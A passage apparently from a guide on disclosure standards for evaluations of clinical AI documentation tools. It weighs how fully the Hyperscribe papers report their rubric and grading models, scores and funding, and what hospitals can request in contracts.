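| Dates | Calibrated in March 2026; clinician rubrics expire in March 2027 |

The Hyperscribe papers largely meet this standard. Shah and colleagues name the model that wrote the rubrics, publish the spread of scores and the agreement between clinicians, and declare who funded the work and who works for Canvas. They do not name the model that did the grading, although they refer readers to a public repository for its prompt. They also do not report separate scores for the two kinds of rubric. A hospital can ask in its contract for the grading model's name and the separate scores, along with notice of any change to the models.
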